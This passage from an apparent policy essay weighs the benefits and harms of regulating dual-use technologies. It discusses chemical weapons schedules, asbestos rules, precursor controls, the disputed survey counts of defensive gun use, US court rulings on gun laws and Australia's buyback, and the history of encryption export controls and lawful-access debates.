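Members have extended the lists only once. In 2018 attackers in England used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The general purpose criterion already made Novichok a weapon, but it was not on any schedule. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding it. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes how Russia objected at first, then agreed once the others had accepted chemicals that it proposed. In November 2019 members added Novichok agents and a group of carbamate nerve agents to Schedule 1, which brought them under the declaration and inspection rules. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the attack, even though these substances have practically no lawful use.

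### Weighing cost and risk together: asbestos in US law

The chemical weapons treaty separates the decision about danger from any estimate of what a rule will cost. For forty years, American law on industrial chemicals combined the two. That law mostly addressed accidental exposure rather than misuse, but the same weighing of benefits against harms applies to both, and a court examined it in unusual detail.

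The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". To decide what was unreasonable, the agency had to weigh the health risk against the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the economic effects of a rule. It then had to choose the least burdensome restriction that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer when inhaled.

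Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The EPA had estimated that the rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But the cost per life varied widely between products. By the agency's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each, and banning asbestos shingles would cost $72 million to $106 million per life. The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more people over the same period than the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

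The court also objected that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without costing intermediate measures such as warning labels or exposure limits. It found that the agency had given too little attention to the dangers of substitutes as well. Most of the lives the EPA expected to save depended on banning asbestos brakes and similar products, and the judges wanted to know whether cars with other brakes would crash more often. In the terms of the previous section, the court wanted *aH* − *bB* for each product and each possible restriction, with the harm from substitutes included.

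Much of this is sound cost-benefit analysis. Combining a good ban with a bad one and reporting only the total does not justify the bad one. But the EPA bore the entire burden of proof, and the required calculation was so demanding that the agency did not use the same provision to ban another existing chemical before Congress rewrote it. The bans on uses that had already ended and on several minor paper and felt products survived, while asbestos brakes and gaskets stayed legal. Whether a rule passes a benefit-to-harm test can depend more on who must produce the numbers and how exact they must be than on the actual benefits and harms.

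Since the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016, the EPA must decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk based on its harms (*H*), without considering cost. If the risk is unreasonable, the agency must restrict the chemical enough that it no longer is. The EPA considers costs and benefits (*B*) only afterwards, when it chooses among restrictions and deadlines. It can also grant time-limited exemptions for critical uses that have no feasible alternative. The act removed the earlier requirement that the agency choose the "least burdensome" restriction.

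In March 2024 the EPA used the new procedure to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. Eight of the affected plants made chlorine, using asbestos filters to keep the products apart. The EPA gave these companies at least five years to convert, and up to twelve if they had several plants, so the value of chlorine delayed the ban but did not prevent it. Under the rule's timetable, the ban on most asbestos sheet gaskets began in May 2026, and the last chlorine plants have until 2036.

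Chemical companies and trade associations challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had overturned the first ban. The EPA told the judges in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, then dropped the plan within weeks. In September 2025 it proposed a wider change, to judge the risk of each use of a chemical separately instead of reaching one verdict on the whole chemical. That would restore some of the product-by-product detail that the court had asked for in 1991, though the EPA would still leave costs out of its risk judgments.

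### Precursors: limits on strength and checks on buyers

Many chemicals fall between nerve agents and industrial gases. Ordinary people buy them, and a few people turn them into explosives or drugs. Regulators cannot ban these chemicals and often cannot tell which buyers will misuse them, so they regulate strength and quantity.

People use weak solutions of hydrogen peroxide to disinfect cuts and bleach hair, while bomb-makers want strong ones. Under an EU regulation that has applied since February 2021, shops may not sell members of the public solutions above 12% by weight unless the country runs a licensing scheme and the buyer has a licence. Businesses can still buy stronger solutions, but the seller must check who they are and what trade they are in, and must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The limit is well targeted, with a high *a* for a low *b*, because few households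 need the concentration that misusers want, and applying it doesn't require anyone to judge a customer's intentions.

The evidence on what such controls achieve is better for drugs. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Dobkin and Nicosia studied what happened after US authorities shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine precursors in 1995. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

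The effect did not last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen, as producers found other supplies. If admissions rose back at a steady rate, the operation prevented about four and a half months' worth of them. That was a real benefit, and the operation perhaps imposed little burden, since it targeted two suppliers rather than everyone who buys cold medicine. But anyone who assumed that the effect in the first few weeks would continue would have greatly overestimated it.

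Congress later restricted the customers as well. Since 2006, Americans buying cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor, have had to ask at the counter, show identification and sign a log, and can buy only a limited amount, even if they only want to treat a cold. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Drug Control* (2013) that discoveries of home laboratories fell after 2004, when states began passing similar laws, and rose again after 2007. Drug producers had organised groups of people who each bought a legal amount, and some had changed to a method that needed less pseudoephedrine. Large producers in Mexico kept supplying the American market, and when Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, they switched to a different precursor.

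### Why chemicals can be sorted

Sorting works for chemicals partly because a chemical has a fixed identity. A laboratory can test a sample for sarin, and lawyers can define a family of molecules by their structure, so that a small alteration does not take a substance off the list. Software that designs toxins weakens this advantage by suggesting molecules that nobody has listed, but the general purpose criterion covers those too once someone makes them.

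Quantity also helps, because a military-scale weapons programme needs tonnes of chemicals, and shipments that large leave records. Exporting and importing countries both report their trade, so the OPCW can compare the figures. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe persistent discrepancies, some with innocent causes such as confused units or shipments that left in December and arrived in January. The OPCW can notice when a large amount is missing, but it would probably not notice a few missing barrels.

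The number of producers may matter most. Eight states declared chemical weapons, and relatively few industrial facilities handle Schedule 1 chemicals, so supervising them strictly is affordable and inconveniences few people. This fits Sandberg's observation that bans hold when a technology needs large, visible facilities and few people want it. Chlorine is as clearly defined a chemical as sarin, but too many people make and use it for inspectors to supervise them all. The methamphetamine operation worked while two suppliers dominated the trade, but its effect faded once producers found others.

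## Firearms: disagreement over which uses count and how many there are

Sorting chemicals by lawful use works partly because everyone agrees what phosgene is for and governments can count the tonnes. Neither condition holds for guns in the United States. Most American owners who carry a gun give self-defence as their main reason, but estimates of how often people use guns in self-defence range from under 60,000 to 2.5 million times a year. People also disagree about whether self-defence, hunting or resistance to a tyrannical government should count as benefits at all. These disagreements make it hard to count uses, which is the first step in calculating *B*, the total benefit.

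Harm is easier to count. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded 44,447 gun deaths in 2024, according to *Defensive Gun Use Statistics* (2026), a page by the ammunition seller Ammo.com. Of these, 15,364 were homicides and most of the others were suicides. *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), by the American research institute RAND, reports that hospitals treat 50,000 to 150,000 people a year for non-fatal gun injuries. The total still depends on whether suicides are counted. A gun suicide is an intentional use of a gun to cause harm, but the person harmed is the user. Someone who thinks adults are entitled to run that risk would leave suicides out, which removes more than half the deaths.

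### Counting defensive gun uses

A defensive gun use is an incident in which someone uses a gun against a person they believe is threatening them or committing a crime. Usually nobody fires, and showing or mentioning the gun is enough. No official record lists these incidents, so researchers estimate their number from surveys.

The most famous high estimate comes from *Armed Resistance to Crime*, by the criminologists Kleck and Gertz (1995). In early 1993 their interviewers telephoned random households in 48 states and completed 4,977 interviews. They asked whether anyone in the household had used a gun for protection in the past five years, and whether this had happened in the past twelve months. To count, an incident had to involve contact with another person, a specific crime that the respondent believed was under way, and at least a spoken reference to the gun. Supervisors called back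 everyone who reported a use. About 1.3% of adults said they had used a gun this way in the past year, which implies 2.5 million uses. Leaving out doubtful cases reduced the estimate to 2.2 million.

The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which the Census Bureau runs for the Justice Department, produces much lower figures. According to *Trends and Patterns in Firearm Violence, 1993–2023* (Harrell, Truman and colleagues, 2024), victims threatened or attacked an offender with a gun in 184,300 violent crimes and 96,500 property crimes from 2018 to 2022, or about 56,000 crimes a year. Earlier rounds of the survey produced estimates as high as 116,000 a year (National Academies, *Firearms and Violence*, 2005).

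Two recent surveys used online panels. English (2022), in *2021 National Firearms Survey*, asked gun owners whether they had ever defended themselves or their property with a gun, and 31.1% said yes. Their answers implied 50 million incidents. English divided this by 30, the average number of years respondents had been adults, to get 1.67 million a year. Anestis, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use*, asked about four specific actions towards someone who was threatening the respondent, and 91.7% of respondents said they had never taken any of them.

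| Survey | Respondents | Who got the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey, 1993 | 4,977 adults | Everyone, about the past five years and the past year | 2.2 to 2.5 million uses a year |
| NCVS, 2018–2022 | About 240,000 people a year | People who had already reported a crime against them | About 56,000 uses a year |
| Online panel, 2021 | 16,708 gun owners | All owners, about their whole lives | 1.67 million uses a year |
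| Online panel, 2024 | 3,000 adults with access to a gun | Everyone, about their whole lives and the past year | Under 1% for each action in the past year |

Kleck and Gertz argue that the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) misses most defensive uses. Its interviewers identify themselves as federal employees, know the respondent's name and address, and never ask directly about using a gun. In 1992, 88% of the violent crimes that respondents reported had happened away from home, where having a gun was often illegal, so mentioning its use would often have meant confessing to a crime. These are good reasons to think the NCVS figure is too low, though they don't show by how much.

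English estimates annual defensive gun uses by dividing a lifetime total by 30. Azrael, Blocher and colleagues (2024), in *A Critique of Findings on Gun Ownership, Use, and Imagined Use*, point out that this assumes people use guns defensively at the same rate at every age and in every decade, which English's own data contradict. English also did not require that a defensive use involve a crime, or exclude uses against animals. English replies that a lifetime question avoids a common error, in which people asked about the past year include earlier events. But Kleck and Gertz had already criticised older surveys for relying on lifetime questions and for asking only gun owners, and English did both.

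### How a few false reports inflate the count

Defensive gun use is rare on any estimate, and surveys tend to overstate rare events. The share of people who say yes to a question is

*Rr* + *F*(1 − *r*)

where *r* is the share for whom the true answer is yes, *R* is the share of those people who say so, and *F* is the share of everyone else who wrongly say yes. This is the bottom half of the precision formula for filters, and it causes the same trouble here. Suppose 1 adult in 1,000 really used a gun defensively last year and all of them report it, while 1% of everyone else wrongly says yes. The survey would find 1.1%, eleven times the truth. If every real user lied and said no, it would still find 1%, ten times the truth. Cook and Ludwig (1998), in *Defensive Gun Uses*, make the same point about their own telephone survey.

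Misreporting can raise a survey's estimate of a rare event much more than it can lower it, because people who hide the event can lower the estimate by no more than the true rate, while false reports can come from nearly the whole population. A small rate of false reports hardly matters when the thing being measured is common. If 32% of adults own a gun and 1% of the rest falsely claim to, the survey estimate would be 32.7%.

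Kleck and Gertz's estimate of 2.5 million defensive gun uses is based on about 65 of their 4,977 respondents. There were about 190 million American adults in 1993, so each respondent represented roughly 38,000 people, and two respondents account for about as many uses as the NCVS was finding in the whole country. Someone might wrongly report a use because they misremembered the date, wanted to look brave, or thought of an argument in which they were the aggressor.

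The formula shows only that such errors could explain the gap. In their 1997 reply to David Hemenway, the Harvard researcher who had raised the objection, Kleck and Gertz complained that he had offered no evidence of false reports. Hemenway, Shawah and Lites give some indirect evidence in *Defensive gun use* (2022). They note that the private surveys imply defenders shoot about 200,000 criminals a year, twice the number of people hospitals and morgues see with gunshot wounds of any kind. Some wounded criminals avoid hospitals, and some defenders wrongly think they hit someone, but it would take a great many such cases to explain the difference.

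The 2024 survey has the same weakness, although its researchers are sceptical of high estimates. Twenty of its 3,000 respondents said they had shown a gun to someone threatening them in the past year. Applied to the roughly 100 million American adults with access to a gun, that rate gives about 670,000 people, twelve times the NCVS figure. Either the NCVS misses most defensive uses or a handful of those twenty were mistaken, and the survey is too small to show which.

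### What the different counts do to the balance

Whether gun crimes outnumber defensive uses depends on which survey is used to count defensive uses. Harrell and colleagues report 454,200 non-fatal crimes a year in which the offender had a gun. That is about eight crimes for every defensive use by the NCVS count, but only about one for every four by English's count. The NCVS comparison is fairer because the same interviewers asked the same people about both, but the NCVS may undercount defensive uses by more than it undercounts crimes.

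A similar calculation works for deaths. Suppose that each defensive use saves either one life or none, and ignore injuries. With 56,000 uses a year, 27% would have to save a life to match the 15,364 gun homicides of 2024. With 1.67 million, fewer than 1% would. Nobody knows the real percentage. (Some of those killers would have used another weapon, so the homicide figure overstates what guns add.)

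Not every reported defensive use is a benefit. In a study described by Azrael and colleagues, Hemenway and others sent respondents' own accounts of their defensive gun uses to criminal court judges and criminologists. Most judges rated more than half the incidents as probably illegal, even assuming that the respondent owned and carried the gun lawfully and described events accurately. The criminologists considered only 25% socially desirable. Many of the incidents looked like escalated arguments.

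Researchers also disagree about how much a gun helps in genuine self-defense. Kleck and Gertz cite studies in which victims of robbery and assault who resisted with a gun were less likely to be injured than those who resisted in other ways or not at all. Anestis and colleagues conclude that the literature contains little evidence that defensive gun use prevents injury or loss of property. Victims may use a gun mostly when they have time and distance from the attacker, which would make guns look more protective than they are.

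### Which uses count

Guns have benefits besides self-defence. The US Fish and Wildlife Service estimates that about 14 million Americans hunted in 2022. Many more shoot at targets. These uses are easy to count, but people disagree about how much recreation should weigh against deaths. Farmers also use guns to kill pests and put down injured animals, and few people anywhere object to that.

Deterrence is harder to count because it consists of crimes that did not happen. English asked owners whether the presence of a gun had ever deterred a crime against them, and their answers implied about 1.5 million occasions a year. But an armed shopkeeper who sees an angry customer calm down cannot know what the customer would otherwise have done. If burglars avoid houses because some owners are armed, neighbours without guns benefit too. Guns also attract thieves, who stole about 183,400 guns a year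 from 2018 to 2022, according to Harrell and colleagues. Some of those guns presumably went to people who misuse them.

Some Americans value private guns as a check on government. No survey could measure this benefit, because it depends on an event that may never happen. Opponents think that armed resistance would more likely help insurrectionists than defend democracy, in which case the same use would count as a harm.

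Two people can accept every figure above and still disagree. One may count only lives, while the other also counts the security an owner feels without ever using the gun. A woman whose former husband has threatened her may think she is entitled to a gun whatever the national average. Someone who has lost a child to a stray bullet may ask why strangers' hobbies should count at all. Better surveys would not resolve these disagreements, because they concern what to count and whose interests come first.

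### What the research finds about gun laws

A restriction can be worthwhile even when nobody knows the total benefit of guns, if the restriction's own effects can be measured. RAND has reviewed the evidence on American gun laws since 2018 and published the fifth edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy* (RAND, 2026), in January. According to We Are The Mighty's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026), the review finds consistent, measurable effects for a few laws, including safe-storage requirements and waiting periods that limit access to guns during a crisis, while the effects of many others remain unproven.

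RAND's method explains why the second group is so large. The 2024 edition covered more than 200 combinations of a policy and an outcome (The Trace, 2024). Reviewers accept only studies that can plausibly separate a law's effect from other causes, and they grade the evidence for each combination as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. They found supportive evidence, the top grade, that laws requiring owners to keep guns away from children reduce suicides among young people, and that "stand your ground" laws, which remove the duty to retreat before using deadly force, increase gun homicides. The evidence on whether assault weapon bans reduce mass shootings was inconclusive.

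These grades rate the strength of the evidence, so a law with an inconclusive grade could still have a large effect. Few states change any one law in a given year and mass shootings are rare, so even a useful ban might not produce a clear change in the statistics.

Across its editions, the review has found very few acceptable studies of how laws affect defensive gun use, hunting or recreation. Researchers have some estimates of *a*, the share of harm a law removes, but almost none of *b*, the share of benefit it removes. A safe-storage law may slow an owner who needs a gun at night, for example, but hardly anyone has measured how often that delay matters.

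### Australia's 1996 law and its revision

Australia decided by law which uses count. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, the federal and state governments agreed to ban most private ownership of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns. They also agreed to register all guns and to require each owner to have a "genuine reason", such as hunting, sport or farm work, but not self-defence. The governments bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the country's stock. Excluding self-defence, the central use in the American debate, made *b* much smaller in Australia.

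Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before its 1996 gun law, and they fell faster afterwards. Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016), in the medical journal *JAMA*, found that gun deaths fell by about 3% a year from 1979 to 1996 and about 5% a year from 1997 to 2013. But suicides and homicides by other means, which had been rising, also began to fall, so the researchers concluded that they could not attribute the faster decline to the law. Something else may have been reducing violence and suicide generally. The fall in deaths by other means does suggest that people did not simply switch methods.

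Baker and McPhedran (2007) extrapolated the trends from before 1996 and found that later gun homicides were close to the predicted number, while gun suicides were below it. The method has trouble detecting an effect on homicide because the number was already small and a steadily falling trend cannot continue below zero. Leigh and Neill (2010) compared states instead of relying on the national trend. Gun suicides fell most where the buyback had removed the most guns per person, which is better evidence that the law had an effect. Their results for homicide were less precise.

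The dispute is also about mass shootings. Australia had 13 with at least five victims killed between 1979 and 1996, and none in the following two decades. Critics reply that New Zealand, which had not banned the guns Australia banned, also had none for many years after 1997.

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The older one had a gun licence and legally owned six guns. That month New South Wales passed a law limiting most licence holders to four guns and farmers and some sport shooters to ten. It also shortened licences from five years to two and tightened the rules on fast-firing guns. In January 2026 the federal parliament authorised a new national buyback, stricter import controls and a larger role for the intelligence services in background checks. Some state governments objected to sharing the cost.

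Limiting how many guns a person may own makes some sense under the test. An owner's fifth rifle is usually worth less to them than the first, so the loss to lawful users is small. But an attacker rarely needs more than a few guns, so the limit by itself may prevent little harm. Rules on rapid fire and on who may hold a licence probably matter more.

### Judging guns by type

The United States has also tried to separate useful guns from dangerous ones, mostly through import rules. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, the government admits foreign guns that are "particularly suitable for or readily adaptable to sporting purposes". For handguns, officials award points for size, weight, calibre and safety features, so a small, cheap pistol fails and a large target pistol passes. In 1989 they used the sporting test to block imports of many semi-automatic rifles with military features, and in 1998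 they extended the block to rifles that take large military magazines.

The officials who apply the rule count hunting and organised competition as sport, but not casual target practice or self-defence, which is the main reason many Americans buy a gun. The rule also covers only imports. American factories can make and sell guns that foreign factories may not ship to the United States, so domestic production is likely to replace much of the blocked supply.

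Maryland's highest court applied a similar idea to American-made guns in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985). A robber had shot Olen Kelley, a grocery worker, with a cheap short-barrelled revolver, and Kelley sued the companies behind it. The judges refused to hold makers liable for selling handguns in general, since the state allowed people to own them, but made an exception for small, cheap, poorly made and inaccurate guns known as "Saturday night specials". They reasoned that these guns were too unreliable for sport or self-protection but convenient for criminals, so makers and sellers should pay the victims.

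The features are useful to both groups, which weakens this reasoning. A low price helps a robber but also a poor tenant who wants protection in a dangerous neighbourhood, and a small gun is easier for anyone to carry.

In 1988 Maryland's legislature ended this liability and created a board to list the handguns that dealers may sell. Voters upheld the law in a referendum that November. The board considers how easy a gun is to conceal, how accurate and well made it is, and how useful it is for sport, self-protection or police work. Unlike the import officials, its members must therefore count self-defence as a benefit. They weigh these factors by judgement rather than a formula, much as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do when they place a chemical on a schedule.

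### Why the Supreme Court rejected balancing

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court struck down Washington's handgun ban by five votes to four, holding that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a gun at home for self-defence. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected any test in which judges weigh that right against public safety. He argued that putting a right in the Constitution takes away the government's power to decide case by case "whether the right is really worth insisting upon". Under *Heller*, the right covers weapons in common use for lawful purposes, but governments may ban "dangerous and unusual" ones. Because handguns were the weapon Americans most often chose for defending their homes, the city could not ban them, regardless of its crime figures.

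In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer defended weighing whether a law burdens the protected interest out of proportion to the good it does for other important interests. He reviewed the statistics on gun deaths and the conflicting studies of handgun bans, and concluded that when the evidence is this uncertain, judges should generally defer to legislators, who are better placed to assess it. He accepted that the ban burdened self-defence, but saw no less restrictive measure that would have reduced handgun deaths as much.

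Breyer and Scalia disagree about who should bear the uncertainty. Under Breyer's approach, a court can uphold a law because nobody can show that it fails, which would leave the right weak wherever the data are poor, as they are for defensive gun use. Scalia's approach allows a court to strike down a law even if strong evidence shows that it saves lives.

Under the common-use test, lawyers still have to show how many people own a type of gun. A standard source is English's survey, which estimated that 24.6 million Americans have owned an AR-15 or similar rifle. A critique by Azrael, Blocher and colleagues (2025) found that about 65 legal briefs had cited the survey. They object that it counts everyone who has ever owned such a rifle, so a rifle that changed hands can appear twice. English's figure of up to 44 million rifles is nearly double the industry's own estimate of how many were made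 or imported between 1990 and 2020. In his *Heller* dissent, Breyer objected to the test itself. If popularity protects a weapon, he argued, a gun becomes legally protected because legislators failed to ban it before it sold well, so the outcome depends on timing instead of danger.

After *Heller*, many lower courts kept weighing public safety against the burden on gun owners. The Supreme Court stopped them in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), which struck down New York's requirement that people show a special need before carrying a handgun in public. If the Second Amendment's text covers what someone wants to do, the government must now show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Breyer, dissenting again, began by noting that guns killed 45,222 Americans in 2020, and argued that judges are poorly equipped for historical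 analysis. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court eased the test slightly. It upheld a ban on guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders and said that a modern law need only match the principles behind old ones.

The Court issued two more rulings in June 2026, both against restrictions. On 18 June it sided with a Texas man who had challenged a federal ban on gun possession by certain drug users (Quinn, *Supreme Court sides with Texas man who challenged law barring drug users*, 2026). A week later, in *Wolford v. Lopez*, it struck down a Hawaii law that barred people with carry permits from taking guns into shops, restaurants, petrol stations and other private property open to the public without the owner's consent (CBS News, *Supreme Court strikes down Hawaii law restricting guns on private property*, 2026). The state had relied on a colonial-era ban on hunting on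 private land, but six of the nine justices found that ban too different from Hawaii's law (Roll Call, *Supreme Court invalidates Hawaii gun possession law*). Under this test, Hawaii could not have justified the law by estimating how many shootings it would prevent.

On 30 June, the US Supreme Court agreed to decide whether states and cities may ban certain guns outright (Lucas, *Supreme Court to Decide Fate of State and Local Gun Bans*, 2026). The Duke Center for Firearms Law counted 56 firearms cases for the justices to discuss at their conference on 28 September (*SCOTUS Gun Watch 9/8/2026*, 2026).

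## Encryption: when useful and harmful uses cannot be separated

Regulators can target harmful uses of guns much more easily than harmful uses of encryption. A dealer can turn away a buyer with a criminal record, and a state can list the pistols that shops may sell. But a bank and a blackmailer can use the same encryption software, and an outsider who intercepts their messages cannot tell them apart.

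Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can unscramble it. People rely on it when they pay online or lock a phone. Police access to encrypted data depends mainly on who holds the key. With ordinary email or cloud storage, the company usually has one, so a court can order it to hand over readable data. With end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the devices at each end have the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it carries.

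A government that wants to read a suspect's messages could make companies use keys short enough to guess, keep a spare key, or install software that checks messages before a phone encrypts them. Companies don't know which customers will later become suspects, so they would have to make the change for all of them.

Limiting encryption to short keys is the simplest case. Anyone with enough computers can read messages encrypted this way, so criminals and honest users lose their protection in roughly the same proportion. The share of harm removed, *a*, is about equal to the share of benefit removed, *b*, and the targetedness ratio is close to 1. Multiplying the value ratio by 1 leaves it unchanged, so the restriction is worthwhile only if encryption as a whole does more harm than good. For kitchen knives, by contrast, the value of the technology and the value of a restriction were separate questions.

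A spare key is harder to assess. As long as only officials with a warrant use it, honest users lose little except some privacy, but if a spy copies it, they could all lose their protection at once. So *b* is roughly the chance of a theft multiplied by the share of the benefit that the theft would destroy. Suppose encryption does a tenth as much harm as good, and a spare key would let the police prevent a fifth of that harm. The key would then gain 2% of encryption's benefit. If a theft would wipe out a year's benefit, the key is worth having only if the chance of theft is below 2% a year. Nobody has a good way to estimate that chance, and people who disagree about spare keys mostly disagree about how high it is.

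### American controls in the 1990s

For decades the US government kept encryption products on the Munitions List alongside weapons, so companies needed a State Department licence to export them. It wanted to protect American military and diplomatic messages while keeping strong encryption away from foreign adversaries.

By the mid-1990s, companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found the key to a message encrypted at this strength in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations.

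The limit on the strength of exported encryption was like the EU's cap on the strength of hydrogen peroxide, but it could not separate legitimate users from criminals as well. Households have little use for strong peroxide. But a shopper sending a card number needs encryption that will defeat a well-equipped thief, and encryption that good will also defeat many police forces. Although the limit applied only to exports, it also affected Americans by reducing the supply of strong encryption products at home.

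The government's other approach was key escrow, in which someone keeps a spare key for officials to use with legal authority. In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with a warrant could get both halves. Each call carried a field of data that investigators needed to identify the chip and recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge this field. The receiving chip checked it with a code only 16 bits long, so about one random forgery in 65,536 would pass. A criminal who did this could keep the strong encryption and shut out the police, while the government still held honest users' keys. The system could therefore lose much of its *a* without reducing its *b*. Using the chip was voluntary, and few people bought it.

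### Two arguments from 1996

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study the dispute. The council's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), concluded that "on balance, the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages" and that widespread use was inevitable in the long run. The second conclusion is a separate argument, because it concerns how much restrictions could achieve rather than whether the benefits exceed the harms.

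The argument about advantages compares the value of encryption's benefits with its harms. The committee described how encryption could protect credit card numbers that a simple program could pick out of unencrypted traffic, trade secrets that foreign intelligence services wanted, and banks, power grids and air traffic control systems that depended on secure communications. It also described how encryption could help terrorists and other criminals hide their plans and prevent American spies from reading foreign governments' messages. The committee weighed these benefits and harms by judgement, without calculating a numerical total for either side.

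It also objected to describing the dispute as privacy against security. Encryption helps the police by preventing economic espionage and serves national security by protecting the power grid. Part of the benefit *B* is therefore prevented crime, which is as hard to count as the burglaries that armed householders deter.

The argument from inevitability is that restricting encryption in one country would shift its production to others. The National Research Council committee reasoned that export controls could slow the spread of encryption products but could not contain the knowledge behind them. Foreign companies could build strong encryption into their own products, and American controls might even help them win customers. This reasoning would apply even if encryption did more harm than good, because an ineffective restriction is not worth having. Conversely, the benefits of encryption would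 be a reason not to restrict it even if only a few companies could make it.

Although the committee thought widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run, it did not recommend abolishing export controls. It wanted companies to be able to export products with 56-bit keys easily, and stronger ones to approved customers who would provide decrypted information in response to a lawful request. Keeping some controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust, which is much the same idea as Toner's adaptation buffer for AI. But the committee opposed any domestic ban, partly because people had many technical ways to get around one.

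The government moved slowly in the same direction. In late 1996 it transferred commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's controls, and for two years it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. So two years after the committee had considered 56-bit encryption adequate for most commercial purposes, a criminal organisation could afford to break it.

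In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most customers abroad, usually after a single technical review. Restrictions on embargoed countries remained. The later spread of encryption fits the committee's prediction. In 2016, for example, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for about a billion people. But this doesn't test the prediction well, because by then the government had stopped trying to prevent the spread.

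Weak encryption still put people at risk years after the policy that required it ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many web servers still accepted the short keys required by the 1990s export rules, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them. An attacker who exploited this flaw, known as FREAK, could then work out the key in a few hours on rented computers.

### What the wiretap figures count

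Encryption does harm mainly by hiding other crimes, and the longest-running count of this comes from American wiretaps. Judges and prosecutors report each wiretap to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes the totals in its *Wiretap Report 2025*. Investigators encountered encryption 13 times in 2015, when judges authorised 4,148 wiretaps. In 2025 they encountered it 525 times, and in 486 of those cases they could not read the messages. Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that year, so investigators encountered encryption in 30% of them, or 37% excluding the 329 wiretaps for which the office had no data from prosecutors, who report on encryption.

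The trend is real, but the number of times investigators encounter encryption is a poor measure of harm, and it can fall even when the problem has not eased. According to the *Wiretap Report 2024*, investigators encountered encryption 608 times in 2,297 wiretaps in 2024. The number was 14% lower in 2025 because there were fewer wiretaps. This was largely because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of cases in 2024 and went from 1,157 wiretaps to 416.

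Investigators may also avoid seeking wiretaps they expect to fail. Authorisations have fallen by 58% since 2015, and nobody knows how much of that fall encryption caused. If it caused all of it, and every missing wiretap would have been unreadable, the 2025 count of blocked wiretaps would be about 2,900 instead of 486. That is an extreme assumption, since the backlog, government shutdowns and changed priorities explain some of the recent fall. The count also leaves out locked phones and, as the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) notes, interceptions under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

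In other ways, the figures overstate the harm. They count obstructed wiretaps, not crimes committed because a wiretap failed. About half of the 2025 applications listed drugs as the most serious offence. Investigators who cannot read messages may still solve a case with an informant or location records. Arrests from wiretap investigations rose by 3% in 2025 even though wiretaps fell by 24%.

Officials have made mistakes with such counts too. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said it had been unable in 2017 to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices that it had legal authority to search. In 2018 it admitted counting many devices more than once, and the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

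To estimate *H*, researchers would have to know how many crimes the police would have prevented or solved with access, and to estimate *B*, how many thefts, frauds and acts of espionage encryption stopped. Both are counts of things that did not happen, so the obstructed wiretaps, which are recorded, get more attention than they deserve.

### The case for access and the reply

Police and governments argue that encryption has taken away a power that democratic societies long accepted. In Martin (2026), *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, a British government spokesperson says that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the same should apply online. The National Research Council's committee observed in 1996 that governments have always claimed a right to open mail and tap telephones for the common good. Unbreakable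 encryption lets an individual prevent such access, even when a judge has approved the search.

Child-protection groups worry more specifically that encryption will hide abuse images from technology companies. Many investigations start when a company finds such images on its service and reports them. Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, called this material crucial to criminal investigations, as Agence Europe reported in *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Every year that an abuser goes undetected may mean more assaults on the same child, and people who give that harm great weight may accept a considerable loss of privacy to prevent it.

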